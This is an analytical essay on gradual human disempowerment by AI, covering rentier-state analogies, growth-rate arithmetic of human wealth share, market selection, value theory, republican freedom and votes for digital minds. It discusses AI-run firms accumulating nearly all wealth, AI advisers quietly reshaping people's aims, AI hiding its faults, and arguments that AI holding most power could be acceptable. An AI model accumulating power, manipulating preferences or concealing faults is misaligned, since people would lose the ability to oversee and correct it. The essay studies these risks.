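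Even if oil protects autocrats, their citizens may still gain. Ploeg (2011) asks why Botswana and Norway succeeded with resource wealth while other countries did badly. The political scientists Eibl and Hertog draw a starker contrast between two autocracies, Oman and Equatorial Guinea. Each country received slightly over $8,000 per person a year in resource rents between 1995 and 2014, and each had a single ruler for decades. In Oman, deaths of young children fell 94%, from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea they fell 59%, from 263 to 109, and most people remained in extreme poverty. Omanis gained far more capacity than Equatorial Guineans, although neither population chose its government.

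### From oil to AI

Kulveit and colleagues apply the rentier argument to states that get most of their revenue from AI. Governments now have a reason to educate people and keep them productive, because they tax people's work. That reason would weaken if AI companies paid most of the taxes. A universal basic income funded by AI profits could make the problem worse, because the state would gain economic leverage over citizens, who used to have leverage over it.

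Drago and Laine (2025) base the argument of their essay series *The Intelligence Curse* on the comparison with oil states. They argue that powerful organisations invest in ordinary people because those people bring in money or can threaten the organisations' hold on power. AI that replaces labour would remove the financial reason. They answer the objection that parents will always want human teachers by pointing out that someone still has to fund the schools.

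Suppose a school costs the state 10 and raises its pupils' lifetime earnings by 50. At a tax rate of 30%, the state gets 15 back, so even a ruler who cares only about revenue will build the school. If AI does most of the work the pupils were training for, and the school raises their earnings by only 5, the state gets back just 1.5 of the 10 it spent.

The ruler might still build the school to keep the peace. Eibl and Hertog argue that a credible threat of revolt led some autocrats, including Oman's, to create welfare states. Suppose a revolt would cost the ruler 1,000, and the school lowers the chance of one by a percentage point. That reduction is worth 10, which is just enough to justify the school when added to the 1.5 in taxes. If AI surveillance means the school lowers the risk by only a tenth of a percentage point, its total return falls to 2.5, and this ruler closes it.

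The calculation assumes that the ruler cares about nothing else, which becomes a less safe assumption as the state grows richer. If its revenue rises from 100 to 2,000, the school's cost falls from 10% of revenue to 0.5%, so even a slight wish to see children educated might be enough for the ruler to fund it. Voters could also insist on schools. But neither possibility gives citizens the protection that the ruler's self-interest did.

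Drago and Laine suggest tracking the share of state revenue that comes from corporate taxes, as opposed to taxes on people, to tell when the curse is taking hold. In 2022, corporate taxes provided 11.5% of revenue in the average member of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Their own comparisons show the limits of this relative measure. Oil provides about 30% of revenue in Norway, and mining provides about a third in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Yet Norway has saved over $300,000 per person in a public fund, while the World Bank estimates that almost three quarters of Congolese people were living on under $2.15 a day in 2024. Drago and Laine attribute the difference to the stable democracy and competent civil service that Norway had before it found oil. A country with similar institutions might handle AI revenue well too, but it would have to keep them working after it stopped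 needing its citizens' labour.

Haber and Menaldo's method suits the question about AI, since the worry is that a given country will change when its revenue does. Their null result therefore gives existing democracies some reassurance. But no country in their data could do without human workers, soldiers and officials. Oil replaces a state's tax base, while advanced AI could also replace its workforce. Drago and Laine add that AI, unlike oil, does not run out, so it would not give a sensible ruler the same reason to develop other industries and the people who work in them.

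### Revolt and emigration

Citizens of an oil state can rebel, and the ruler needs soldiers and police officers to stop them. AI might take away both advantages. Kulveit and colleagues point out that soldiers and police officers can refuse orders, and that a government can't harm their families too badly without losing their support. Automated police and weapons would remove both limits on the government. Drago and Laine don't think the Omani route will work in states funded by AI. They expect better surveillance and cheap autonomous drones to make armed uprisings hopeless, and they note that a ruler who grants welfare under threat can withdraw it once the threat passes.

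Duvenaud describes a different route to the same result. If 30% or 40% of people had no job, plenty of time and AI to help them organise, they could protest far more effectively than people do now. He thinks governments would find this intolerable and restrict civil liberties, and that they could do so because they would no longer need people to move around freely and go to work. He also expects citizens who live on one fixed pool of payments to see each other's political influence as a threat, though he concedes that this effect would be weaker if they could persuade the government to enlarge the pool.

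These predictions assume that the government controls the AI systems and that its opponents have much weaker ones. The first assumption may fail if the systems refuse to fire on crowds, as a human soldier might. Their developers could train them to refuse unlawful orders, but a government would have good reason to ask for systems without that training.

Emigration works as a safeguard only if another country will let people in. A worker who leaves an oil state can offer useful labour to an employer abroad. Drago and Laine argue that rich countries admit immigrants mainly for their economic contribution, so opportunities to emigrate would shrink along with the value of human labour. This is too strong as a general claim, since countries also take in refugees and their citizens' relatives. But these routes depend on another government's goodwill, and by the time someone wants to leave a state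 funded by AI, every other rich country may also depend on AI for its revenue.

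## Share and the long-run direction of civilisation

AI-run firms could come to own almost everything without taking anything from anyone, if their wealth kept growing faster than people's. Suppose people and AI-run firms start with equal wealth, and people's wealth grows by 5% a year while the firms' grows by 10%. After 50 years, people are about 11 times richer and hold 9% of the total. After 100 years, they are about 130 times richer than at the start and hold 1%.

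### How a gap in growth becomes dominance

People's wealth shrinks by about 4.5% a year relative to the firms' wealth, so the ratio between them halves every 15 years, however rich both sides become. The general formula is

human share = 1 / (1 + *R* × ((1 + *a*) / (1 + *h*))ᵗ)

where *R* is the firms' starting wealth divided by people's, *a* and *h* are the yearly growth rates of the firms' and people's wealth, and *t* is the number of years.

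A head start only delays the decline in people's share of wealth. If people began with 99% of all wealth, their share would fall to half after about 99 years and to 1% after another 99. A smaller difference in growth rates also delays the decline. If people's wealth grew by 5% a year and AI agents' by 5.5%, people's share would take about 500 years to fall from half to 9%.

Spending can open the same gap, as in the earlier example of people who spent half of what their capital earned. People could protect their share by buying stakes in AI-run firms. If those stakes made up half of people's wealth and they reinvested all their returns, the human share would settle at about a third. That works only if the firms accept outside investors and keep paying them, but the landed aristocrats found that many of the fastest-growing firms needed little outside money.

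### Which savers and forecasters end up with the wealth

Economists have long argued that markets move wealth towards whoever makes the best decisions. Lawrence Blume and David Easley worked out when this is true. *Market Competition and Selection* (Blume and Easley, 2007) summarises their 1992 model, in which each trader has a rule for how much to save and how to divide the savings among bets on what will happen next. If one trader's rule makes their share of wealth grow faster on average than anyone else's, that trader eventually owns everything. A trader's share grows fastest if they save at least as large a fraction as anyone else and divide the savings in proportion to the true probabilities.

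A later paper, Blume and Easley (2006), in *If You're so Smart, why Aren't You Rich?*, lets traders choose their savings and bets to suit their own preferences. When markets are complete, meaning that people can trade a claim on every possible event, only patience and the accuracy of beliefs determine who survives. Attitudes to risk make no difference. The formula appears in Blume and Easley (2008), in *Market Selection and Asset Pricing*:

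survival index = ln *β* − *D*

Here *β* is the trader's discount factor, the weight they put on next year's well-being relative to this year's. *D* measures how far their beliefs are from the truth, as the average logarithm of the ratio of the true probability to the believed one. Any trader whose index is below the highest in the market ends up consuming almost nothing.

Suppose 60% of years are wet and 40% are dry. AI systems know this, but people think the odds are even, which gives people a *D* of 0.020. If both groups have a *β* of 0.95, the ratio of people's wealth to the AI systems' wealth halves about every 34 years in the simplest version of the model. If people have a *β* of 0.98 instead, their index is −0.040 and the AI systems' is −0.051, so people eventually hold almost all the wealth even though they forecast worse.

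Patience can therefore make up for mistakes, but people may find patience harder than AI systems do. People need to eat, and their heirs may spend what they saved. An AI system with no use for consumption could reinvest everything, and the index doesn't depend on what the wealth is for. This is one way the long run might escape everyone's control. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse list a future shaped by evolutionary forces rather than deliberate choice among the dangers.

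The traders who lose everything in these models do so through trades they wanted to make. Someone who is sure that half of all years are wet thinks a century with 60 wet years is very unlikely, so she sells her claims to consumption in that future to buy more in the futures she expects. An impatient trader sells future consumption to have more now. Neither made a mistake, given their beliefs and preferences on the first day. But the model's traders live forever, while in a real family, the people who spend the money are often not the ones who later go without.

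The result can fail when markets are incomplete. If some traders are too optimistic about an asset, they may bid its price so high that well-informed traders reasonably decide to save less and spend more. The well-informed traders' share of wealth then dwindles, leaving the wealth with the optimists. Real markets are incomplete because nobody can buy insurance against every way that AI might develop. Better forecasts alone therefore do not guarantee that AI systems would end up with all the wealth.

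Blume and Easley also assume that the total supply of goods never exceeds a fixed limit. Under that assumption, if someone's share falls to zero, their consumption does too. In the example with growth rates of 5% and 10%, the human share also approaches zero, but people get richer every year.

Owning the firms might protect people less than it seems. Blume and Easley describe a model by Dutta and Radner (1999) in which firms that maximise the expected value of their dividends almost surely go bankrupt, because they keep too little money to survive a long run of losses. If new firms' policies vary enough, then after a long time nearly all surviving firms will be ones that did not put their owners' returns first.

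### What a small share costs different values

Whether people should mind holding 1% of a vast total depends on what they want it for. Some values are satiable, meaning that a fixed amount of resources comes close to satisfying them, as with wanting good health, a comfortable home and time with friends. Other values are proportional, so that twice the resources do twice as much good. Wanting there to be as many happy lives as possible is an example.

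Suppose a satiable value reaches *x*/(*x* + 10) of its maximum when people direct *x* units. People then reach half the maximum with 10 units and 99% of it with 990. The table compares what people achieve with a 1% share to what they would achieve by directing everything.

| Total resources | Units people direct at a 1% share | Satiable values: part of what was possible | Proportional values: part of what was possible |
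|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 10% | 1% |
| 10,000 | 100 | 91% | 1% |
| 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 99.9% | 1% |

People with satiable values lose almost nothing by having only a 1% share of a large enough economy, but people whose values are proportional to resources lose 99% of what was possible, however large the economy is.

Kulveit and colleagues write that relative disempowerment would be "an enormous loss of human potential" even if quality of life never fell below today's level, because people could no longer direct resources to the ends they choose. That fits the last column of the table much better than the satiable column. The claim also measures loss against an unusual baseline, in which people direct all of the larger economy. If people once directed all of a 100-unit economy and now direct 10,000 units of a million, they can do a hundred times more for their proportional values than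 before, but 99% less than if they directed the whole million.

That comparison assumes that people could have had the million without giving up their share. If they could have reached only 50,000 units by themselves, directing 10,000 is a loss of 80%. If they could have reached only 5,000, it is a gain of 100%.

This reply is weaker over very long periods, because growth may only determine how soon civilisation reaches physical limits. In Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia*, MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that the first wave of space settlement could claim nearly all the resources that will ever be available. After that, people could not use any galaxy that AI systems held.

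Many people probably have both kinds of values. Trammell's Forethought essay on labour describes a woman whose enjoyment of her own consumption levels off, but who also values each unit she spends on creating happy artificial minds. Suppose she gets a value of 10(1 − e^−*x*) from consuming *x* units herself and 0.1 from each unit she spends on the minds. She consumes the first 4.6 units and spends the rest on the minds. Her total value is 109 with 1,000 units and 10.4 with 10 units, so losing 99% of her resources reduces it by 90%. If she did not care about the minds, she would lose almost nothing. Her proportional values would hardly show while she was poor, so it is risky to infer from people's present wants that a small share would always satisfy them.

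### How much of the future each view requires

MacAskill and Moorhouse put futures on a scale where extinction scores 0 and the best future that humanity could feasibly reach scores 1. They call a future "mostly great" if it scores above 0.5. This is very hard to achieve under proportional values. Humanity's descendants could affect about 20 billion galaxies, so a future in which an ideal society filled the Milky Way would score only one 20-billionth, unless somebody else put the other galaxies to very good use. People with 1% of the galaxies, or 200 million, could add only 0.01 to the score by their own efforts.

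MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that few moral views with an upper limit on value are as easy to satisfy as the one in one of the essay's illustrations, on which a flourishing society limited to our solar system might score 0.8. If the limit applies to the value of the whole universe, and the universe contains many other civilisations, humanity can make only a tiny difference to the total. Over such a small range, each extra unit of resources adds about as much value as the last, so in practice value is proportional to resources on this view.

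Another view caps the value humanity can add and counts good and bad things separately. On this view, goods anywhere can soon bring the score close to its maximum, but one star system's worth of terrible things, spread thinly through all the settled galaxies, can pull it below 0.5. Someone with this view could be fully content with a 1% share for her own projects and still have a great deal at stake in what AI systems do with the other 99%.

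MacAskill and Moorhouse conclude that most plausible moral views are demanding, but this depends on their reasons for rejecting undemanding views, which a reader could dispute. They object, for example, that if a view adds up goods and bads before applying a limit, a tiny change in the balance can turn a worthless future into a great one. Someone who finds that easier to accept than caring about 20 billion galaxies will not be persuaded. The argument also concerns the value of the whole future, and most people's concern for their own lives and families is probably far easier to satisfy.

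Even for proportional values, the outcome depends on how people use their share as well as on its size. The essay argues that the best uses of resources may produce far more value than typical ones. Suppose the best use is 1,000 times as valuable per unit as the typical one. People who directed all resources but used them in typical ways would achieve 0.1% of the possible value. They would achieve ten times as much by directing only 1% of resources and using them in the best way.

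In the second Forethought essay, MacAskill estimates that the expected value of the future, if humanity survives, is 5–10% of what it could be. If people directing everything would achieve 10% of what was possible, a fall to a 1% share would reduce that by 9.9 percentage points, not 99. Measuring against the full potential therefore overstates the loss from AI systems, because it includes value that people would never have realised.

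### Buying a good future with a small share

Someone with a small share can still get most of what they want if other people want different things. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine a multi-millionaire who wants every Roman coin that shows Julius Caesar. He could probably buy most of them with a tiny fraction of the world's wealth, because few other people care as much about them. Similarly, if most people would be happy with a flourishing Milky Way and a small group wanted as many happy lives as possible, the small group could take the other galaxies, and both would get nearly everything they wanted.

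The same kind of trade could work between people and AI systems. If people's values were satiable and the AI systems' were proportional, the AI systems would lose very little by giving people one galaxy in 20 billion. MacAskill and Moorhouse recommend giving even a small fraction of resources to views that are easy to satisfy, since this would use few resources on a cosmic scale. They don't propose a way to get whoever holds the remaining resources to agree.

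Trade does much less for people with proportional values. A buyer who wants every galaxy has to outbid others who also want every galaxy. The two sides gain only if some use of a galaxy suits both. For example, if one side values happiness and the other values wisdom, a society of very happy and very wise people could suit both. MacAskill and Moorhouse think such overlap is unlikely when each side has a very particular idea of the best use.

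A majority can also vote to ban something it doesn't value but a minority values highly, and then the minority can't buy it at any price. A collector with a millionth of the world's wealth and a millionth of the votes could buy the Caesar coins but couldn't stop a ban on collecting them. Threats are another danger, because someone who cares about animals might have to pay a richer party not to mistreat them, losing resources without gaining anything she values.

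### Rules that outlast shares

People might not need a large share later if they establish good rules while they still have one. Suppose that, in the example with growth rates of 5% and 10%, an early law takes 1% of the AI-run firms' wealth each year and gives it to people, who reinvest it. The human share is then 23% after 100 years, instead of 1%, and eventually settles at 22%. Even if people had started with only 1% of all wealth, they would hold 22% after 100 years, so in this example the law matters far more than their starting share.

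MacAskill argues in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* that decisions made this century could have lasting effects. He expects uncertainty about the future's value, measured as variance, to fall by about a third over the century. In a summary of the essay, *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, he lists mechanisms that could make early decisions last, including a global concentration of power, widespread settlement of space and the first immortal beings. He isn't confident that any of them will happen, but thinks they are likely enough to make early work on them valuable.

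The rule for allocating galaxies could greatly affect the human share of space. If whoever arrives first may claim a galaxy, the fastest-growing party will probably get most of them. If a treaty divided 20 billion galaxies equally among the roughly 8 billion people now alive, each person would get more than two. Once the total was fixed, faster growth would no longer reduce the human share, but trade still could. Blume and Easley's result applies directly in this case, so impatient owners would gradually sell their galaxies to patient ones.

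The treaty could forbid sales, but that would also prevent the exchanges that let people with different values all get most of what they want. One milder restriction is a limit on borrowing, which would at least stop someone with a mistaken forecast from betting away income they have not yet earned. *A Case for Incomplete Markets* (Blume, Cogley and colleagues, 2015) proposes a way of comparing markets with and without restrictions of this kind when traders hold different beliefs.

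It is more doubtful whether people with a small share could keep any of these rules in force. After 100 years, the 1% levy would leave AI-run firms with only 37% of the wealth they would have had without it, so they would have a strong reason to get rid of it. If they repealed it at that point, the human share would fall from 23% to under 3% within 50 years. A weaker party's rights depend on somebody strong enough to enforce them. Even a very rich group can lose political power, as the British landed aristocracy did when it lost its veto over taxes.

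Small yearly risks also add up. A rule with a 1% chance of repeal each year has a 37% chance of lasting a century. To have an even chance of lasting 1,000 years, its yearly risk must be no more than about 0.07%. Few human laws have lasted that long, though a superhuman enforcer might make repeal less likely.

MacAskill describes such an enforcer in the summary. Decision-makers would write a constitution, build an AGI whose goal is to enforce it, and give the AGI enough power to do so. The rule would then depend on whether the AGI had understood the constitution and kept its goal, rather than on the size of the human share. The constitution would also bind people who had no part in writing it. MacAskill and Moorhouse warn that the first generation able to fix its values permanently might do so before thinking them through. A constitution that people could amend would reduce this danger, but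 whoever gained control of the amendment process could then remove people's protections.

### When a loss is permanent

A 1% human share of influence today could still grow. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (October 2026), by Mikołaj Sienicki and Krzysztof Sienicki, therefore counts a loss of influence as permanent disempowerment only if people have no realistic way of ever reversing it. Even a prosperous society could be permanently disempowered, and it could keep the forms of human authority after losing the influence behind them.

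Sienicki and Sienicki represent people's effective influence at a given time by a number from 0 to 1, and the chance that people keep or regain it by a separate probability. Neither influence near 0 nor a low chance of recovery proves that the loss is permanent. To show permanence, one has to explain why each realistic way of regaining influence would stay blocked. Sienicki and Sienicki acknowledge that the influence scale has no units or agreed method of measurement. Anyone using it would have to decide which kinds of influence matter and how to count influence that only a few people hold.

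The separation is still useful, because the human share is evidence about the present state but much weaker evidence about recovery. Suppose people have fallen to a 1% share in the example with growth rates of 5% and 10%, and then impose a levy of 3% a year on the firms' wealth. They would hold half of all wealth again after about 45 years. A 1% share is therefore not permanent as a matter of arithmetic, but it would be difficult for people to impose the levy on firms that own 99% of all wealth.

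How likely the loss is to be permanent depends on how quickly people's chances of recovery shrink. If people have a constant 1% chance of regaining their influence each year, the chance that they fail for 300 years in a row is only 5%, and they will almost certainly succeed eventually. If the yearly chance instead starts at 1% and falls by 4.5% a year, as fast as people's wealth falls relative to the firms', the chance that they never succeed is about 80%, even though recovery remains possible every year.

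A falling share can therefore lead to permanent disempowerment if every way of regaining power depends on relative wealth, as buying out the firms or winning a conflict would. The link is weaker if some ways don't depend on wealth, such as a right, reliably honoured by AI systems, to amend the constitution, or asking AI systems that would return power on request. By Sienicki and Sienicki's definition, people with 1% of the world's wealth and such a right would not be permanently disempowered, but people with 40% would be if they had lost all meaningful influence over the world's course and could never change the rules.

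## Whether a smaller share is a loss in itself

Suppose none of the dangers in the earlier sections occurs. People direct 200 of the world's 2,000 units, and these buy them much better lives than their earlier 90 did. The law still protects what they own, and AI systems spend the other 1,800 units in ways most people approve of. It would be hard to name anyone harmed by the fall in people's share from 90% to 10%, but some philosophers would still call it a loss.

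### Having enough

In "Equality as a Moral Ideal", the philosopher Harry Frankfurt argued that it doesn't matter morally whether people have equal amounts of money, only whether each has enough. He called this the doctrine of sufficiency. As *Is Harry Frankfurt's 'Doctrine of Sufficiency' Sufficient?* (2016) explains, "enough" here means reasonable contentment, which can vary with a person's aims and circumstances but doesn't depend on what others have. If people were reasonably content with 90 units, they should be content with 200, however much the AI systems hold.

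Most egalitarians would agree that everyone should have enough. The case for ignoring share needs the stronger claim that differences above that level don't matter at all. *Is Harry Frankfurt's 'Doctrine of Sufficiency' Sufficient?* finds critical problems in Frankfurt's original arguments. Even if the doctrine is right about money, it has problems when we apply it to AI.

One difficulty is that how much influence is enough depends on a person's aims, which an AI adviser can change. If a woman once hoped to run her town, but her assistant gradually talked her into wanting only a quiet life, she now has enough influence without having gained any.

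Influence also differs from money. We can say how much food a person needs without knowing how much her neighbour has, but one vote is worth a lot in a committee of three and almost nothing against a bloc of eight. Whether people have enough power to protect themselves depends on how much others have. A defender of Frankfurt could point out that many people live contentedly without ever voting, but most of them live among voters who want much the same protections.

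### Barnett's impartial argument

Barnett's view allows for some human losses. In online comments on gradual disempowerment, he argues that the gains to AI systems might count too. Few people now regret the aristocracy's loss of influence, partly because the Industrial Revolution left most non-aristocrats better off. If AI systems have interests that matter morally, we should include those interests when judging a future in which they hold most of the power.

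Barnett thinks the line between minds that can feel and minds that can't is a much more plausible moral boundary than the line between biology and silicon. He compares AI systems to children, whom most of us want to grow up, become independent and pursue their own goals, as long as they do so peacefully and lawfully. He says individuals could decide how to respond, as aristocrats did when some of them became industrialists, and might even join the AI systems by uploading their minds to computers. He concedes that his view is extremely unpopular now, but he expects that to change.

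The argument works only if AI systems have interests of the right kind, and nobody knows how to establish whether they do. If AI systems feel and want nothing, the 1,800 units can benefit only people. The comparison with children is also imperfect. Parents usually pass on many of their values and leave most of their property to their children when they die, whereas AI systems would take over from people who are still alive.

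The larger problem is that impartiality sets no limit on how far humanity's share should shrink. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, call a being a super-beneficiary if it is superhumanly efficient at turning resources into well-being. They list many ways in which a digital mind might become one, including lower living costs, faster thinking and more intense pleasures. They observe that, on a simple utilitarian view, we should transfer everything to such minds and let humanity die out once it was no longer useful to them. Barnett does not draw that conclusion, because he wants the law to protect what people own. But that protection depends on respect for property and agreements, which doesn't follow from impartially adding up well-being.

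### Power that nobody uses

The political philosopher Philip Pettit gives a reason to object even to a generous majority. He holds that one party dominates another to the extent that it can interfere arbitrarily in choices the other is in a position to make. Interference is arbitrary if the interfering party doesn't have to take account of the other's interests or opinions. As with domination in Bales's sense, having the ability is enough, even if it is never used. In Pettit's example, a horse whose rider lets it wander wherever it likes still isn't free, because the rider could pull the reins at any moment.

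In *Friendly AI will still be our master*, Sparrow (2023) applies this to superintelligent AI. He argues that a pet with a kind owner is still a pet, however much freedom it has. He says people should avoid depending on an AI's goodwill partly because that goodwill might not last, but mainly because such dependence is itself a form of slavery. On this view, an agent that could override its user already dominates her.

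Sparrow argues that an AI that asks people what they want and then does it would not be enough to keep them free, because a government's power is compatible with its citizens' freedom only if they can contest its decisions and, in the last resort, overthrow it. People could not overthrow a superintelligence. He concedes that an AI whose makers guarantee that it will never want to harm anyone pushes republican ideas about freedom to their limits, but he says people would need an AI that could not act against their interests. He doubts that anyone could build one, and warns that permanently fixing an AI's motives would also lock in any mistake in its idea of what people's interests are.

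Freedom in Pettit's sense, the absence of domination, doesn't depend directly on a person's share of power. A citizen of a large republic holds a tiny fraction of its power and can still be free, because rules she can contest restrain everyone else. Humans with 10% of the world's output could be free in the same way. But restraining a stronger party takes some power, so share matters until people have enough to enforce the rules.

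Sparrow's test may be too strict. The rest of humanity could overpower any one of us, as Barnett noted, and a country's army could usually seize its government. If the mere ability to do this amounted to domination, nobody would ever have been free. Republicans can answer that the ability doesn't count when thousands of people would have to agree to break the law and many of them would refuse. The same answer would apply to a large number of independent AI systems that held one another to the law, but not to a single superintelligence or a bloc of copies that always act together.

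Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, objects to Sparrow's argument on the grounds that a perfectly good God would also have power over us that we could neither resist nor remove, so anyone persuaded by Sparrow ought to hope that God doesn't exist. People who want there to be a God must therefore reject one of Sparrow's premises. Luck also notes that Pettit wondered whether only god-like or machine-like creatures could sustain the republic he describes. In Charles Sturt University's *Super-AI*, an article about the paper, Luck says that a loss of freedom need not be what makes such a future bad if the agent causing it gives people as much freedom as possible while keeping the ability to interfere for the right reasons.

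Readers who would not welcome a God can accept Luck's parallel and still keep Sparrow's conclusion. For readers who would welcome one, Luck's reply replaces one difficulty with another, because his God is good by definition but people would have to find out whether an AI was good. The AI might be much better at hiding its faults than they were at finding them.

### A say in the rules

Another argument, based on democracy, is that people should help write the rules they live under. But in an electorate of a million independent voters, each has about a 0.08% chance of casting the deciding vote, and those who lose a vote must obey a law they opposed. If helping to write the law means having a noticeable effect on it, most citizens of large democracies have never done so.

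*Rule Over None II* (Kolodny 2014) defends democracy on grounds of social equality. On this view, where some people rule and others only obey, the rulers stand above the rest, and an equal vote is part of what it takes for people to live together as equals. Kolodny denies that democracy is justified because it gives people what they want or realises "a kind of autonomy or self-government".

This account explains why a falling share can be harmless. When a country where only men can vote extends the vote to women, men's share of the electorate falls from 100% to about 50%. If everyone votes independently, each man's chance of casting the deciding vote falls by about 29%. Men have lost influence by both measures, but on Kolodny's view they have lost nothing they were entitled to keep.

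Whether people would be entitled to keep their influence over AI systems depends on what AI systems are. If they have the moral standing of persons, equality seems to require giving them votes, and the human share should fall as men's share did when women gained the vote. If they are only tools, they can't be anyone's superiors, and the complaint is against whoever controls them. Social equality doesn't require humans to have a particular share of influence in either case.

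*Democracy and Social Equality* argues from a series of cases that political inequality is at best contingently related to social inequality. The basketball coach from Bales's discussion might illustrate this, since he gives the orders in training and the players may still regard him as an equal over dinner. But the coach is a weak guide to a civilisation that AI systems run, because nobody could leave it the way a player can leave a team.

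### An AI majority that always votes as people wish

Imagine that 11 AI members join the committee of nine people. They hold 55% of the votes and could pass any motion by themselves, but they always vote the way most of the nine people want. The people get the same decisions they would have reached alone. Whether they have lost anything depends on why the AI members vote this way.

| Why the AI members vote as people wish | One person's swing probability | Do people get what they want? | Are they free of domination? | Do they have a say? |
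|---|---|---|---|---|
| A rule that people can enforce makes them copy the human majority | 27% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| They choose to copy it and could stop | 27% | Yes | No | Only while the AI members allow it |
| They happen to hold the same opinions | 0% | Yes | No | No |

Humans have 45% of the votes in every row, and the minutes of the meetings would look the same. Someone who thinks having enough is all that matters has no reason to prefer one row to another, except as insurance against a change of mind. In the bottom row, people have luck, in Barry's sense, but no power. Pettit and Kolodny would both object to that row, and their objections are strong, because if people there changed their minds, nothing else would change.

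The middle row is a harder case. People's votes settle the result, perhaps for centuries, but Sparrow would still call those people unfree. Someone unconvinced by his argument could reply that an arrangement that has worked for centuries deserves some trust, and that no constitution offers more than a reasonable expectation that powerful people will keep to it. I think the practical difference is that people in the middle row, unlike those in the top row, could not repair the arrangement if it failed.

 

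Bales also mentions the possibility that AI systems could steer civilisation by shaping what people believe and prefer. He doesn't count this as disenfranchisement, though he thinks it raises similar issues. If the AI members had shaped the nine people's opinions, even the top row would be misleading.

If AI systems matter morally, the top row has a problem of its own. Its 11 AI members have votes that they are never allowed to use as they see fit, and people can interfere with these members at will. By Pettit's definition, people would be dominating them.

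### Copies, votes and stipends

Giving AI systems equal votes would remove that objection, but people couldn't then keep a fixed share as the number of AI systems grew. Suppose there are 8 billion people and 8 million AI systems with the same moral claims, and the number of AI systems doubles every year. With one vote each, people would hold about half the votes after ten years and 0.1% after 20. To keep the human share at 50% after 20 years, each person's vote would have to count as much as about 1,000 AI votes.

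Shared income raises the same difficulty. A fund that pays 8 billion people $10,000 a year each costs $80 trillion a year. If the number of digital minds doubles for 20 years and they receive equal shares too, the same fund pays less than $10 each. A person could not live on that, though a digital mind might. Dividing the money by need would favour digital minds even more. In one of Shulman and Bostrom's illustrations, the energy that keeps one person alive for a month could run ten digital minds for a year, supporting 120 times as much life.

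Shulman and Bostrom conclude that a society that wants to avoid this must either favour people over minds with equal or greater claims, or restrict how fast digital minds reproduce. To judge whether restrictions would be fair, they ask what we would accept among ourselves. If people could duplicate themselves, we would probably change the constitution to stop elections going to whoever could afford the most duplicates, perhaps by making the creator and the duplicates share a single vote. If people could have a baby every few minutes, we might require parents to post a bond for each child's needs, or issue a limited number of permits.

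Sharing a vote works well in a small case. If eight copies of one model join the nine people with a single vote between them, and a motion needs six of the ten votes, each person's swing probability is 24.6%, compared with 27.3% before the copies joined and 0.4% if the copies each had a vote and voted as a bloc. The remedy is weaker when the minds are not exact copies. A developer could make each one slightly different, and copies that live separate lives for years may come to differ as much as human twins, who each get a vote. A rule against gaining votes by making duplicates would not limit the votes of a trillion digital minds that really were distinct.

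It also would not settle claims on resources. The forum post *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)* objects that the paper seems to confuse one mind outweighing a human with many minds doing so together. Limits on copying address only the second problem. A single mind that experienced a thousand years in each calendar year would cast one vote, but it might still have a far stronger claim than any person to the electricity it ran on.

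People might claim a right to favour their own kind, as states do when they spend more on their own citizens than on poorer foreigners. This is the most direct argument for valuing the human share in itself. Shulman and Bostrom don't rule it out, but they warn that people once used similar reasoning to justify oppressing other human groups. They add that an appeal to community would not exclude AI systems that had become part of the community. Many people might be closer to an AI colleague than to a human stranger on another continent.

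A community can also govern itself without a large share of the world's people or resources. Iceland does so with about 0.005% of the world's population, but Icelanders would lose nearly all their say over their own affairs if they joined a single world electorate. People and AI systems could likewise vote in separate electorates, with equal votes inside each. This would avoid the conflict between equal votes and human self-government, but it would leave open how much land and energy each electorate gets. A fast-growing digital population could reasonably object to a permanent division.

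Shulman and Bostrom favour a compromise on how to divide resources. They compare giving everything to people, giving everything to super-beneficiaries, and giving super-beneficiaries 99.99% and people 0.01%. By total utilitarian standards, the third option is about 99.99% as good as giving super-beneficiaries everything. They think that, from an ordinary human point of view, it may also be at least 90% as good as giving people everything, because digital minds would make the world so much richer. For people to direct as much with a 0.01% share as they do now, output would have to grow 10,000-fold, which would take about 56 years at 18% a year.

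To keep the bargain, Shulman and Bostrom suggest creating a supermajority of contented digital minds that want to uphold it. They consider whether designing minds to consent would be wrong, as many people think it would be to engineer a child's preferences genetically, and see two differences. Programmers have to give a digital mind some preferences, so there is no natural default to leave alone. It might also be possible to build minds without buried wishes that conflict with their designed preferences.

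Their comparisons for a protected minority include the elderly, the white rhino and the British royal family. Sparrow would probably say that the rhinos prove his point, since they survive only because people choose to protect them. If people designed the AI majority to serve them and kept control over it, people would hold the unchecked power. The republican objection is hard to meet for both sides unless each can restrain the other, and a side with only 0.01% of the power could not do that.

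### Whose share?

All of these calculations treat people as one party, but the human share can stay the same while most people lose nearly all their influence. For example, people might direct half of total output as it grows from 100 units to 2,000, while a small group comes to direct almost all of that half.

| Group | Units before | Share before | Units after | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
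| The 400 richest people | 5 | 5% | 970 | 48.5% |
| Everyone else | 45 | 45% | 30 | 1.5% |
| All people | 50 | 50% | 1,000 | 50% |

Humanity's share of influence is unchanged, and in absolute terms people together direct 20 times as much as before. But almost everyone alive directs a third less than they did and has lost nearly all of their individual share.

Votes can mislead in the same way. If the 11 AI members of the committee always vote as people wish, it matters which people. If all 11 belong to one of the nine human members, that person decides every question and the other eight have no say, even though every decision follows a human's wishes. Bales lists AI takeover and the seizure of power by a group using AI as separate routes to disempowerment.

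The reasons for caring about share apply fully to this case, but they concern individuals and their relations to one another. Frankfurt would count how many people no longer have enough. Pettit would ask whether the 400 can interfere unchecked in everyone else's lives, and Kolodny would ask whether they rank above everyone else. The fact that the 400 are human makes little difference to any of these questions. Only loyalty to the species gives a reason to be reassured by the 50%, and it is odd to feel reassured on behalf of a group when almost all its members have become poorer and weaker.

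The human total can also fall while most people gain. Bales remarks that a cruel dictator's loss of control over a society differs from the loss of democratic control. Suppose AI systems took all 970 units from the 400 and divided 100 of them among everyone else. The human share would drop from 50% to 6.5%, but nearly everyone alive would direct more than four times as much as before. Whether they were also freer would depend on whether they could hold the AI systems to the new arrangement, which they had been unable to do with the 400.
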